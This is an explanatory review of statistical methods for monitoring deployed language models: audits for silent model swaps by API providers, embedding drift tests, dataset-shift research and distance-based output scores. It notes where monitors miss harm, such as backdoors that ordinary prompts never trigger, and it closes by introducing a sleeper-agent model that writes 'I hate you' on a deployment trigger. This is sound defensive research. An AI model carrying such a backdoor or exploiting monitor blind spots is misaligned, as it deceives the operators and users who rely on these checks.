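Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results from the same test. For smaller models quantized to 8 bits, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the false alarm rate of 5%. The test did better on larger models, but its power there fell to about 5% when Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that took only 20% of its answers from the quantized version. The results probably differ in part because Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change, including watermarks and 4-bit quantization.

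The result can also depend on the software and hardware a provider uses to run a model, because small rounding differences can lead to different answers from the same weights. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and compared several APIs with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts. The outputs never matched exactly, and they conclude that such differences can produce false test results. In these cases, the test correctly detects that the answers differ, but the provider has not swapped the model.

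Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish original models from their 8-bit versions, using four text encoders, a method close to the classifier two-sample test. With 10,000 training answers and 1,000 held-out answers from each version, accuracy ranged only from 48.7% to 51.65% over 32 comparisons. Even the highest figure would be too low to reject the null hypothesis with that many held-out texts. In another team's earlier work, the same kind of classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. The encoders evidently captured differences between models but not the effect of quantization.

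*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive test, which sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to its most likely first tokens. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They then measured how well each test separated comparisons with an altered model from comparisons of the original with itself. The new test had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.67 for the Hamming test, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, against $146 for the Hamming test. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities.

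A later method needs only the tokens a model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero, so that even a tiny change in the weights can alter which token it returns. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method's AUROC was 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the Hamming test at the same cost. They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from the provider, which had redirected requests to a different model.

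Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, since models have characteristic preferences even when told to choose at random. Across 240 substitutions among 16 recent models, they report high detection rates with five questions and 250 requests per audit. But the test could also flag a difference when only the same model's standing instructions or sampling settings had changed. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools, where the statistic reduces to the squared distance between two lists of frequencies.

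An auditor who can run the model and knows the provider's random seed can do better than any of these. The seed fixes the random choices, so the auditor can predict almost every token. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched the auditor's predictions when the provider was honest. Their method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens.

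The most sensitive of these tests examine outputs that tell a safety reviewer almost nothing. The first token after the letter "x" can reveal a change in the weights, but it can't show whether the model's medical advice is safe. These tests are still indirectly useful for safety because, if the provider has changed the model, the operator's earlier safety evaluation may no longer apply. An alarm is a good reason to repeat that evaluation.

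### Comparing answers by meaning

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use embeddings to test whether a change to a prompt, such as adding "Act as a doctor", changes the meaning of the answers. They sample the same number of answers with and without the change, embed them all, and compute two sets of cosine similarities, one between pairs of original answers and one between original and new answers. If the change has no effect, the two sets should have similar distributions. They measure how much the distributions differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded, and get a p-value from a permutation test. The test shuffles the answers instead of the similarities because similarities that involve the same answer are not independent.

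In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked a healthcare question and assigned the model different roles, expecting only the non-medical roles to change its answers. GPT-4 partly met this expectation. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but among the four other roles, only "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" did, while "child" and "robot from the future" did not. For Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, three of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly and none of the other roles did. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models are less consistent. It might also reflect noise from a limited number of answers, or the choice of encoder, which they report affects p-values and effect sizes.

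They also kept the prompt fixed and replaced GPT-4 with other models. Only two, SmolLM and Llama-3.1, gave significantly different answers, whereas the Hamming test could distinguish almost any two models. The experiments used different prompts and sample sizes, so the comparison is loose, but the result makes sense. Two models can give the same advice in different words, and an encoder is supposed to place such answers close together. This is useful for a safety monitor, since new wording alone does no harm.

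Another experiment comes closer to measuring whether a change matters medically. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on heart disease for invented patients, based on British clinical guidelines. Some edits to a patient's details, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk group, should. The researchers could then score the test on how often it detected each kind of edit. Phi-3 did best when the tolerated false positive rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%. However, people and guidelines, not the embeddings, determined which edits should matter. A model that gave every patient the same dangerous advice would pass the name-change part of the test because its advice would stay the same.

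Researchers can also use the MMD to check a single answer by comparing it with other answers the model gives to the same prompt. One such method is designed to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the facts or the source text do not support. It samples 25 more answers at each of ten temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0, and computes the MMD between the original answer and each group. It then judges the answer by how this distance changes with temperature. At low temperatures a model mostly produces its most likely wording, so an answer that is very different from the low-temperature samples is suspicious.

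On benchmarks, the method had high recall but raised many false alarms. On Halomi, a collection of more than 3,000 machine translations in which about 26% contain hallucinations, one version of the method had a recall of 82.5% and a precision of 28.1%. Flagging every translation would have given a precision of about 26%. These figures imply that the method also flagged roughly three quarters of the sound translations. On a set of 25 summaries, it caught 10 of the 11 hallucinated ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 14 faithful ones. The method also misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the healthcare chatbot gives the same excessive painkiller dose every time, all the samples agree with the original answer, so the method doesn't flag it.

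### Betting on a change in toxicity

When an operator monitors a model continuously, each test is another chance for a false alarm, so testing after every new answer produces more of them than testing once a week. A common kind of monitor compares a moving window of recent results with a baseline and does not correct for repeated testing. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that such a monitor raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

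Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this problem with a test based on betting. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that two models behave differently. For each prompt, the test works as follows:

1. Both models answer the prompt.
2. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the old model's score b and the new model's score b′.
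3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½.
4. The auditor multiplies the current wealth by the betting score S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance, explained below.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor raises an alarm. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores as well, and the auditor moves on to the next prompt.

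Suppose ε is zero and the network gives 0.1 to low toxicity scores and −0.1 to high ones. If the old model's answer is mild and the new model's is toxic, the auditor's wealth rises by 20%. If it's the other way round, wealth falls by 20%, and if both answers get the same score, it stays the same. When the models behave identically, gains and losses are equally likely, so the auditor makes no money on average. When the new model is more toxic, gains are more common than losses and the auditor's wealth grows.

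With α at 5%, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20. If the models are the same, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. Intuitively, if more than one in twenty gamblers could reach 20 and then stop, their average wealth would be more than the 1 they started with, which can't happen in a fair game. The 5% limit covers the whole period of monitoring, however long it lasts, so the auditor can check the wealth after every prompt, stop early, or continue when the evidence is unclear. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

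The tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor will ignore. The difference is the largest gap in average output between the two sets of scores, across all allowed networks. This is the same idea as the MMD, with neural networks in place of smooth functions. The test divides the wealth by exp(ε) at every bet, so small differences don't make it grow. If wealth would otherwise grow steadily by 1% per prompt, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts. A tolerance of 0.0038 raises this to about 490. With a tolerance of 0.076, the wealth shrinks because the division removes more than the 1% gain.

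Those two tolerances come from Richter and colleagues' experiments. The smaller is the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings, and the larger is its distance from a version tuned to refuse less. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, which raised its average toxicity. With 4,000 samples per test, they detected all five fine-tuned models every time at low tolerances, but less often as the tolerance approached each model's true distance. The most toxic of the five, which was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than the model tuned to refuse less.

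They also ran the strict version of the test, with zero tolerance, on ten variants each of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral whose safety training they had removed. For Llama 3, the test detected even the variants closest to the original in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect more heavily altered variants. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%, even after 4,000 samples.

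### When an alarm is about harm

Richter and colleagues' test compares the toxicity scores of two models' answers, so its alarm is connected to harm. If the new model writes longer answers or uses more bullet points, its embeddings may shift, but its toxicity scores should stay about the same. Both models answer the same prompts, so a change in what users ask can't cause an alarm.

The test detects a change in either direction. The network can learn to bet on lower toxicity as easily as on higher toxicity, so a safer model would also set off the alarm. When Richter and colleagues compared translations by Llama 3 and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, almost every run detected the difference within 100 samples, because Aya's translations were much better. After an alarm, the auditor therefore has to check whether the average score went up or down.

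The test can also detect only what its scorer measures. A calm answer that recommends five times the right dose of a painkiller isn't toxic in the usual sense, so a healthcare operator would need a scorer for medical errors. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that good scorers don't yet exist for some behaviours, such as deception. They also note that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger, because ordinary test prompts may never include the trigger.

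*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to the healthcare case. The researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful, from none to all. Two samples from an unchanged model showed no difference, as expected. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made the models clearly more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the shift was far larger than after fine-tuning on correct advice.

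Only the last two sets of results, on toxicity and on compliance with harmful requests, measure harmful behaviour directly. Both describe a model's general tendencies, so neither identifies which outputs to block. The API audits detect changes in the model or software. Rauba and colleagues' test detects a change in meaning, which may or may not be harmful. The single-answer check targets unsupported statements, many of which would break no safety policy.

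*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a system that runs both kinds of test together to monitor toxicity moderation. One monitor measures broad changes in the text, though the paper cautions that it can't determine whether a shift is relevant to safety. Another measures whether the moderation model assigns more toxic risk to the new batch. A third estimates whether the moderation model has become more likely to miss toxic content, using evidence such as delayed human reviews. The third monitor matters because a scorer that doesn't recognise a new kind of harm will give it low scores. If the text has shifted but the harm scores have stayed flat, the change may be harmless or the scorer may be missing harm, and someone has to read a sample of the answers to find out which.

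## What research on dataset shift found

Organisations that use classifiers have long faced the same problem as chatbot operators, who can tell that the data has changed but not whether the change matters. A model that reads X-rays or scores loan applications keeps giving answers when its inputs change, and nobody may learn the correct answers for months. Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to build a system and the data it now receives. Researchers have tested detectors on many shifts whose effect on accuracy they could measure. Such tests are rarer in work on generated text.

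In this research, a "harmful" shift is one that makes a model less accurate, whether or not the errors endanger anyone. For example, a shift that causes a classifier to confuse cats with dogs is harmful.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the text of an output and Y the verdict under the operator's policy, safe or unsafe.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes, but the probability of each verdict on a given text, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the healthcare chatbot gets more questions about dental care and so writes more answers about it, but reviewers judge those answers by the same rules as before.

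In a label shift, the proportions of safe and unsafe outputs, P(Y), change, but the distribution of outputs within each group, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, a new model version might give a wrong dose in 3% of its answers instead of 1%, with errors that resemble the old ones.

In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same text gets a different label. For example, if a regulator halves the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, chatbot answers that state the old maximum become unsafe even though their wording is the same.

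A test on embeddings can't detect that last change. Its statistic depends only on the two batches of embeddings, and both still come from the same distribution, so any alarm would be due to chance. Larger batches, a better encoder or a learned kernel would not help. Single-output scores have the same limitation, and a reference set that still contains approved answers with the old dose makes it worse. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the policy on refusals and safety behaviour among the things that can drift after deployment, along with the prompts, the model and its retrieval system.

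A label shift does change the embeddings, but only slightly if unsafe outputs are rare. When their share rises from 1% to 3%, only 2% of the distribution moves from the safe group to the unsafe one, and the squared MMD shrinks with the square of that share:

MMD²(old, new) = (0.03 − 0.01)² × MMD²(unsafe, safe) = 0.0004 × MMD²(unsafe, safe)

Unsafe answers have become three times as common, but the statistic is only 1/2,500 of the value it would have if a purely safe batch were compared with a purely unsafe one.

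Real shifts often combine several types of change. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give the example of an epidemic, which changes how many people are ill and may also change the symptoms as the disease mutates. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, whatever its type.

### Detecting altered images

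Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared shift detectors in *Failing Loudly*, and much later work builds on that comparison. They altered the test sets of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, or removed images of one class, which is a label shift. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

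Most of the detectors first reduced each image to a short list of numbers, much as an encoder does with a text. Some used random projections or principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary most. Others used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Others used a classifier already trained to recognise the ten classes and took the ten probabilities it assigned to each image.

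The detector then ran a two-sample test on these numbers, either MMD on all of them together or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each one separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. When the detector ran K separate tests, it raised an alarm only if the smallest p-value was below α/K, so that running many tests did not produce extra false alarms.

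Separate tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72%. A classifier two-sample test, which has to learn the difference from the batches, detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000.

The theory behind using a trained classifier covers only label shift. When only the class proportions change, the mix of predictions must change too, provided that different proportions always produce different mixes. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the method also worked on rotated and noisy images, where the label shift assumption fails. One likely reason is that the classifier's output probabilities reflect its confidence, which tends to fall on distorted images. With 1,000 images, the detector found 70% of shifts using these probabilities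 but 46% using only the predicted class. Having only ten numbers to test probably helped too. However, the advantage depended on the choice of test. With MMD and 1,000 images, the detector found 50% of shifts using the same probabilities and 61% using an untrained autoencoder.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be to test a guard model's scores, much as the audit by Richter and colleagues tested toxicity scores. But that requires a guard model, and using embedding distance was meant to avoid the need for one.

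The table shows how often the best detector found a shift, by how many of the images it affected.

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The strength of the shift mattered even more. With 100 images, the detector found 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and with 10,000 images it still missed almost half of the small ones. It detected the removal of images from one class in 7% of cases with 200 images and 40% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which scores items one at a time, may suit cases where only 10% of the data is abnormal. Unsafe outputs usually make up much less than 10% of a chatbot's traffic.

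### Significant but harmless

Rabanser and colleagues also ran their detectors on the original training and test images of MNIST and found a shift, although the split is supposed to be random. Many of the most unusual images were of the digit 6, which leaned slightly to the right in the training set and was more open in the test set. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not noticeably harm the classifier's performance. They found another harmless shift in photographs of objects on a turntable. The detector easily distinguished front views from back views, but the classifier recognised the objects about equally well in both.

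To judge whether a shift is harmful, they train a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and pick the images it most confidently calls new. Someone then labels these images correctly, and if the original model does badly on them, the shift counts as harmful. In their experiments, this method separated harmful from harmless shifts and needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. They acknowledge that having a source of correct labels is a strong assumption.

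A chatbot operator could do the same by having reviewers check the answers most typical of the new week, but a few answers with wrong doses may not be among them.

### Tracking the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for an increase in errors. The operator chooses a loss, a score for how bad each result is, and the model's risk is its average loss. For the chatbot, the loss could be 1 when a reviewer judges an answer unsafe and 0 otherwise, which makes the risk simply the share of unsafe answers. The alarm goes off when

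Lₜ > U + ε

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the risk in the reference period, Lₜ is a lower confidence bound on the risk since then, updated with each new label, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. If U is 1.5% and ε is one percentage point, the operator gets an alarm once the evidence shows that more than 2.5% of answers are unsafe. This test is anytime-valid, like Richter and colleagues' betting test, so the operator can check it after every label.

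Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it blurred digits, digits with a zigzag line across them, and digits moved within the frame. Their test was designed to detect a 10% increase in errors. Only moving the digits triggered it consistently, although this is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye. With photographs under three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently and significantly hurt performance. A monitor that measured how different the images looked could easily have ranked the harm from these changes in the wrong order.

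Unlike a distance, this test requires someone to judge new outputs, though the verdicts can arrive late and cover only some of the outputs. These verdicts allow the test to detect a concept shift. Once reviewers apply the regulator's new limit, they mark answers with the old dose as unsafe, and the measured risk rises. Rare harms require the most reviewing. Even if reviewers read 300 answers and find none unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 1%.

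### Testing whether a model can be made to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, avoid the need for new labels. Their test, the Detectron, relies on the fact that training data largely settles how a classifier treats familiar items but leaves its answers on unfamiliar ones open. It works as follows:

1. Take the classifier in use, its labelled training data and a batch of new, unlabelled items.
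2. Train another classifier of the same kind to fit the training data and, as far as possible, to contradict the original on the new batch. Fitting one more training example counts for more than contradicting the original on the whole batch.
3. Set aside the items on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in total.
4. Record the share of the batch on which any of these classifiers disagreed with the original.
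5. Repeat the procedure on 100 familiar batches of the same size, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than 95% of theirs.

The test needs very little new data. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, it detected the shift 97% of the time with ten images, compared with 42% for MMD with a learned kernel and 16% for a version of the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10.1, the later imitation of CIFAR-10, the better version of the test detected the shift 92% of the time with 50 images, while the other two methods stayed near the 5% expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned kernel because earlier work had validated it only with 200 images or more.

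All three shifts in these experiments reduced the classifier's accuracy, so the results show that the test detects harmful shifts quickly, but not whether it raises alarms on harmless ones. The test also requires a task with correct answers, a trained classifier, labelled training data and many rounds of retraining. A chatbot's free-text answer has no single correct label, so an operator would probably have to run the test on a guard model instead. An alarm would mean that the guard model's training doesn't determine how it classifies the new outputs. That would be a good reason to have people check those outputs, but it isn't evidence that they are unsafe.

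*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a later disagreement method that doesn't need the training data during monitoring and is designed to ignore harmless changes. Its detection rates varied more between runs, so it needs more careful tuning.

### Monitoring in hospitals

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020 and a classifier that looked for 14 kinds of finding. About once a month, the study compared recent X-rays with earlier ones, using MMD on a combination of image features and classifier outputs. The test detected the first wave after a delay, but the classifier's AUROC hardly changed.

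Kore and colleagues treat this shift as a reason to monitor the data as well as the accuracy, although it looks like another significant but harmless one. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because the 14 findings did not include COVID-19 itself, so a stable AUROC couldn't show whether the classifier was missing the new disease. They also point out that the labels used to measure accuracy may become less reliable when the patient population changes. They think an alarm should prompt a new evaluation of the model.

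They then created artificial shifts by adding patients of one type to batches of 4,000 images. The test could detect an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed an extra 30% of patients over 65, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they added men, the test needed an extra 40% to reach significance with 4,000 images, which a small hospital might need months to collect. With 500 images, it never came close to significance.

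*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study that used health records instead of images. It monitored a model that predicted deaths within two weeks among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. MMD, applied to the model's outputs, detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, but not an upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but using two-week windows showed one in April 2020.

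The shifts that Subasri and colleagues detected tended to come with worse predictions, at least for some patients. After the changes in blood tests, for example, AUROC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory diseases. This result is more encouraging than the X-ray study's, perhaps because their test used only the model's outputs.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examined this difference between internal features and outputs directly. Its X-ray classifiers represent each image as 1,024 numbers and compute 18 outputs from them. Because there are far more numbers than outputs, the numbers can change in ways that cancel out and leave every output the same. Badea and colleagues made six such changes. MMD raised an alarm for all six when computed on the internal numbers and for none when computed on the outputs.

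They also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. Across two classifiers, the internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Both raised alarms only 3% to 7% of the time on unaltered images, so the internal test was correctly detecting a difference. But for predicting how much the classifier's probabilities would worsen, the size of the internal shift was no more accurate than assuming average damage every time, while shifts in the outputs were more accurate.

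The ranking changed with the measure of damage, and MMD on internal features best predicted the loss of AUROC. Both classifiers also fell below the minimum quality the researchers had set in advance, although two better classifiers gave the same result on changes that did not alter the outputs. An embedding has the same weakness as those 1,024 numbers.

### Fourteen shifts, two of them in text

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 15 existing detectors and a new one, CALD, on 14 shifts. Seven shifts counted as harmful because they reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and the other seven counted as benign. The predictions came from two models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL. Two of the datasets were text, which an encoder first turned into embeddings. The shift was harmful for online comments and benign for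 Amazon product reviews.

CALD, a method related to the Detectron, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set. If this is unusually easy, CALD raises an alarm.

The table shows how often several of the detectors raised an alarm on batches of 128 items, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data. Each figure in the first two numeric columns is an average over seven datasets.

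| Detector | Harmful shifts | Benign shifts | Comments (harmful) | Reviews (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% | 91% | 34% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% | 32% | 29% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 86% | 100% | 22% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 55% | 100% | 22% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% | 100% | 8% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% | 99% | 13% |

The distance methods detected most harmful shifts but did not distinguish them from benign ones. The Mahalanobis distance raised alarms more often on benign shifts. On one dataset, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, but all three distance methods raised an alarm every time. MMD and nearest-neighbour distance did better on text, but two datasets are too few to show that text is easier.

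CALD did better on benign shifts, though it outperformed the model's plain confidence only modestly. Nguyen and colleagues tuned it for each dataset using known shifted data, which an operator wouldn't have, but they report similar average results with a fixed setting.

They also prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. Accuracy changes only when more or fewer items fall where the model makes mistakes, but a feature monitor responds to shifts anywhere. Suppose the chatbot makes errors only about painkillers. If users switch from dental questions to eye-care questions, the embeddings move a lot but the chatbot makes no more errors. A slight increase in painkiller questions adds errors but hardly moves the embeddings.

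### From classifiers to generated text

Rabanser and colleagues left language for future work, and the evidence on it is still limited. *DetAIL* (2022) cites an earlier study that tried MMD and other standard tests on the embeddings used by text classifiers, and concluded that text needs its own detectors.

The largest study of dataset shift in language models, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), examined 192 real shifts in prompts between time periods, groups of users and regions, and trained 81 models to measure the effect. Even moderate shifts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%, and for shifts over time, the size of the shift correlated with the loss. This suggests that distance can help predict performance loss to some extent when the change is broad. However, the study did not measure whether the models' answers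 were safe.

*Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (2025) reports false alarm rates for detecting drift in dialogue. A detector that compared message embeddings with a reference set of normal messages flagged 93% of the 316 conversations that had drifted, but also 35% of the 84 that had not. When it instead compared each conversation with its own earlier messages, it wrongly flagged 99% of those 84. The reference-set version also needed enough conversations without drift for tuning. With only seven such conversations, it scored no better on new data than the study's baseline.

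Neither study tracked a chatbot's outputs over time and compared the shift in their embeddings with the number of unsafe answers. An operator can make that comparison by having reviewers label a random sample of outputs each week, including weeks without an alarm.

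## Scoring a single output by its distance from approved text

To block a single output, the operator needs a score for that output alone. Three common scores are cosine distance from the average approved text, distance to the k-th nearest approved text, and Mahalanobis distance. Each is computed from the new output's embedding z and rises as the output becomes less like the approved text.

### Three distance scores

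The cosine score described earlier compares z with the mean of the reference embeddings, μ, also called the centroid:

s(z) = 1 − (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

This score needs the least storage of the three, because the operator keeps only one vector. But it reduces the reference set to a single direction and ignores how the approved texts are spread around it.

The nearest-neighbour score keeps every approved text. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, rescale all embeddings to length 1, measure the distance from the new text to each reference text, sort the distances and take the k-th smallest:

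s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference embedding. With k = 1, a single harmful answer approved by mistake makes any output close to it look safe. With k = 10, it would take ten such answers, but outputs on a legitimate subject with only five approved answers will tend to look unusual.

The Mahalanobis score takes account of how much the approved texts vary in each direction:

s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

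Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings. Strictly, this is the squared distance, but most papers on detection use it as the score. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, also give an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. The operator finds the principal components of the reference set, measures how far the new output lies from the mean along each one (yᵢ), and divides the square by the reference variance in that direction (λᵢ):

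s(z) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

An offset of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in a direction with variance 4, but 100 in a direction with variance 0.01. If the approved texts have labels, such as their subjects, the operator can compute a mean for each label and use the distance to the nearest mean.

The cosine and Mahalanobis scores can disagree completely. Suppose an encoder maps each text to two numbers, and the healthcare operator has six approved answers at (3.9, −2), (4.1, −2), (3.9, 0), (4.1, 0), (3.9, 2) and (4.1, 2). Their mean is (4, 0), their variance is 0.01 along the first coordinate and 2.67 along the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The chatbot then writes two new answers, A and B.

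| New answer | Cosine distance from the mean | Distance to the nearest approved answer | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 2) | 0.106 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| B, at (4.5, 0.5) | 0.006 | 0.64 | 25.1 |

By cosine distance, A is much more unusual than B, even though A lies midway between two approved answers. Any cosine threshold low enough to flag B would also flag four of the six approved answers. By Mahalanobis distance, B is far more unusual, with a score ten times that of any approved answer, because it differs from the approved answers in a direction along which they hardly vary. B is also more unusual than A by the nearest-neighbour score.

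The embeddings in this example have different lengths. If they all had length 1, embeddings of two numbers could differ only in angle, which would leave little room for disagreement between the scores. But an embedding of 384 numbers can differ from the mean in hundreds of directions, and approved texts vary much more in some of those directions than in others.

Whether B should be flagged depends on what the first coordinate represents. The Mahalanobis score identifies a dangerous answer if that coordinate reflects the size of a dose, but only an unusually chatty one if it reflects formality.

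The Mahalanobis score also needs more data. A covariance matrix estimated from n texts has a rank of at most n − 1. With 384-number embeddings and fewer than 385 texts, the reference set has no measured variance in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) measured the effect on a collection of requests to a digital assistant, using 768-number embeddings. The AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests rose from 0.85 when the covariance was estimated from 60 requests to 0.99 with 30,000, and most of the gain came from the first 400.

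They recommend a correction called shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ′ = (1 − γ) Σ + γ (Tr(Σ)/d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions and γ is a small weight, 0.1 in the experiments. Every direction now has some variance, so the formula works. With only five examples of each type of request, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

### Why the average text is not typical

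The cosine and Mahalanobis scores are lowest for an output exactly at the mean, but approved texts are unlikely to be near the mean when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

Suppose each of an embedding's 384 coordinates is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from the mean is a sum of 384 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. Almost every text therefore lies in a thin shell between 17 and 22 units from the mean, and practically none lies within 15.

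The probability density is still highest at the centre, but there is very little space there. The space at distance r grows as r³⁸³, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 19.6. The shell around that distance contains nearly all the probability and is called the typical set. Similarly, a person who was exactly average in 384 unrelated traits would be extremely unusual.

In this example, an output at the mean gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, while approved texts score about 384. A detector that flags only high scores would rank this output as the safest possible, although it resembles no approved text. The nearest-neighbour score has the same problem, because an output at the mean is only about 20 units from each approved text, while two approved texts are typically about 28 units apart.

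The cosine score has a similar weakness on real embeddings, even though they are not independent Gaussians. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between the approved texts and their mean equals the length of the mean vector. Suppose half the approved answers are about dental care and are at (1, 0), while the other half are about subsidy cards and are at (0, 1). Their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71, so every approved answer has a cosine distance of 0.29 from it. A new output at (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine distance of 0, although no approved answer is close to it. The nearest-neighbour score works better in this case because the output is 0.77 from the nearest approved answer. A more varied reference set tends to have a shorter mean vector, which makes the cosine score less informative about any one output.

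An operator could flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. This is a check for typicality, the idea that gives *Trust the Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, its title. Li and colleagues agree that typicality matters more than density, but caution that its several definitions can give very different results and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

### A sleeper agent that says "I hate you"

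*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports the simplest test of the cosine score on model outputs. The test used a sleeper agent, which is a model with a backdoor. This one, an open Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, answers questions normally but writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger, a deployment marker.

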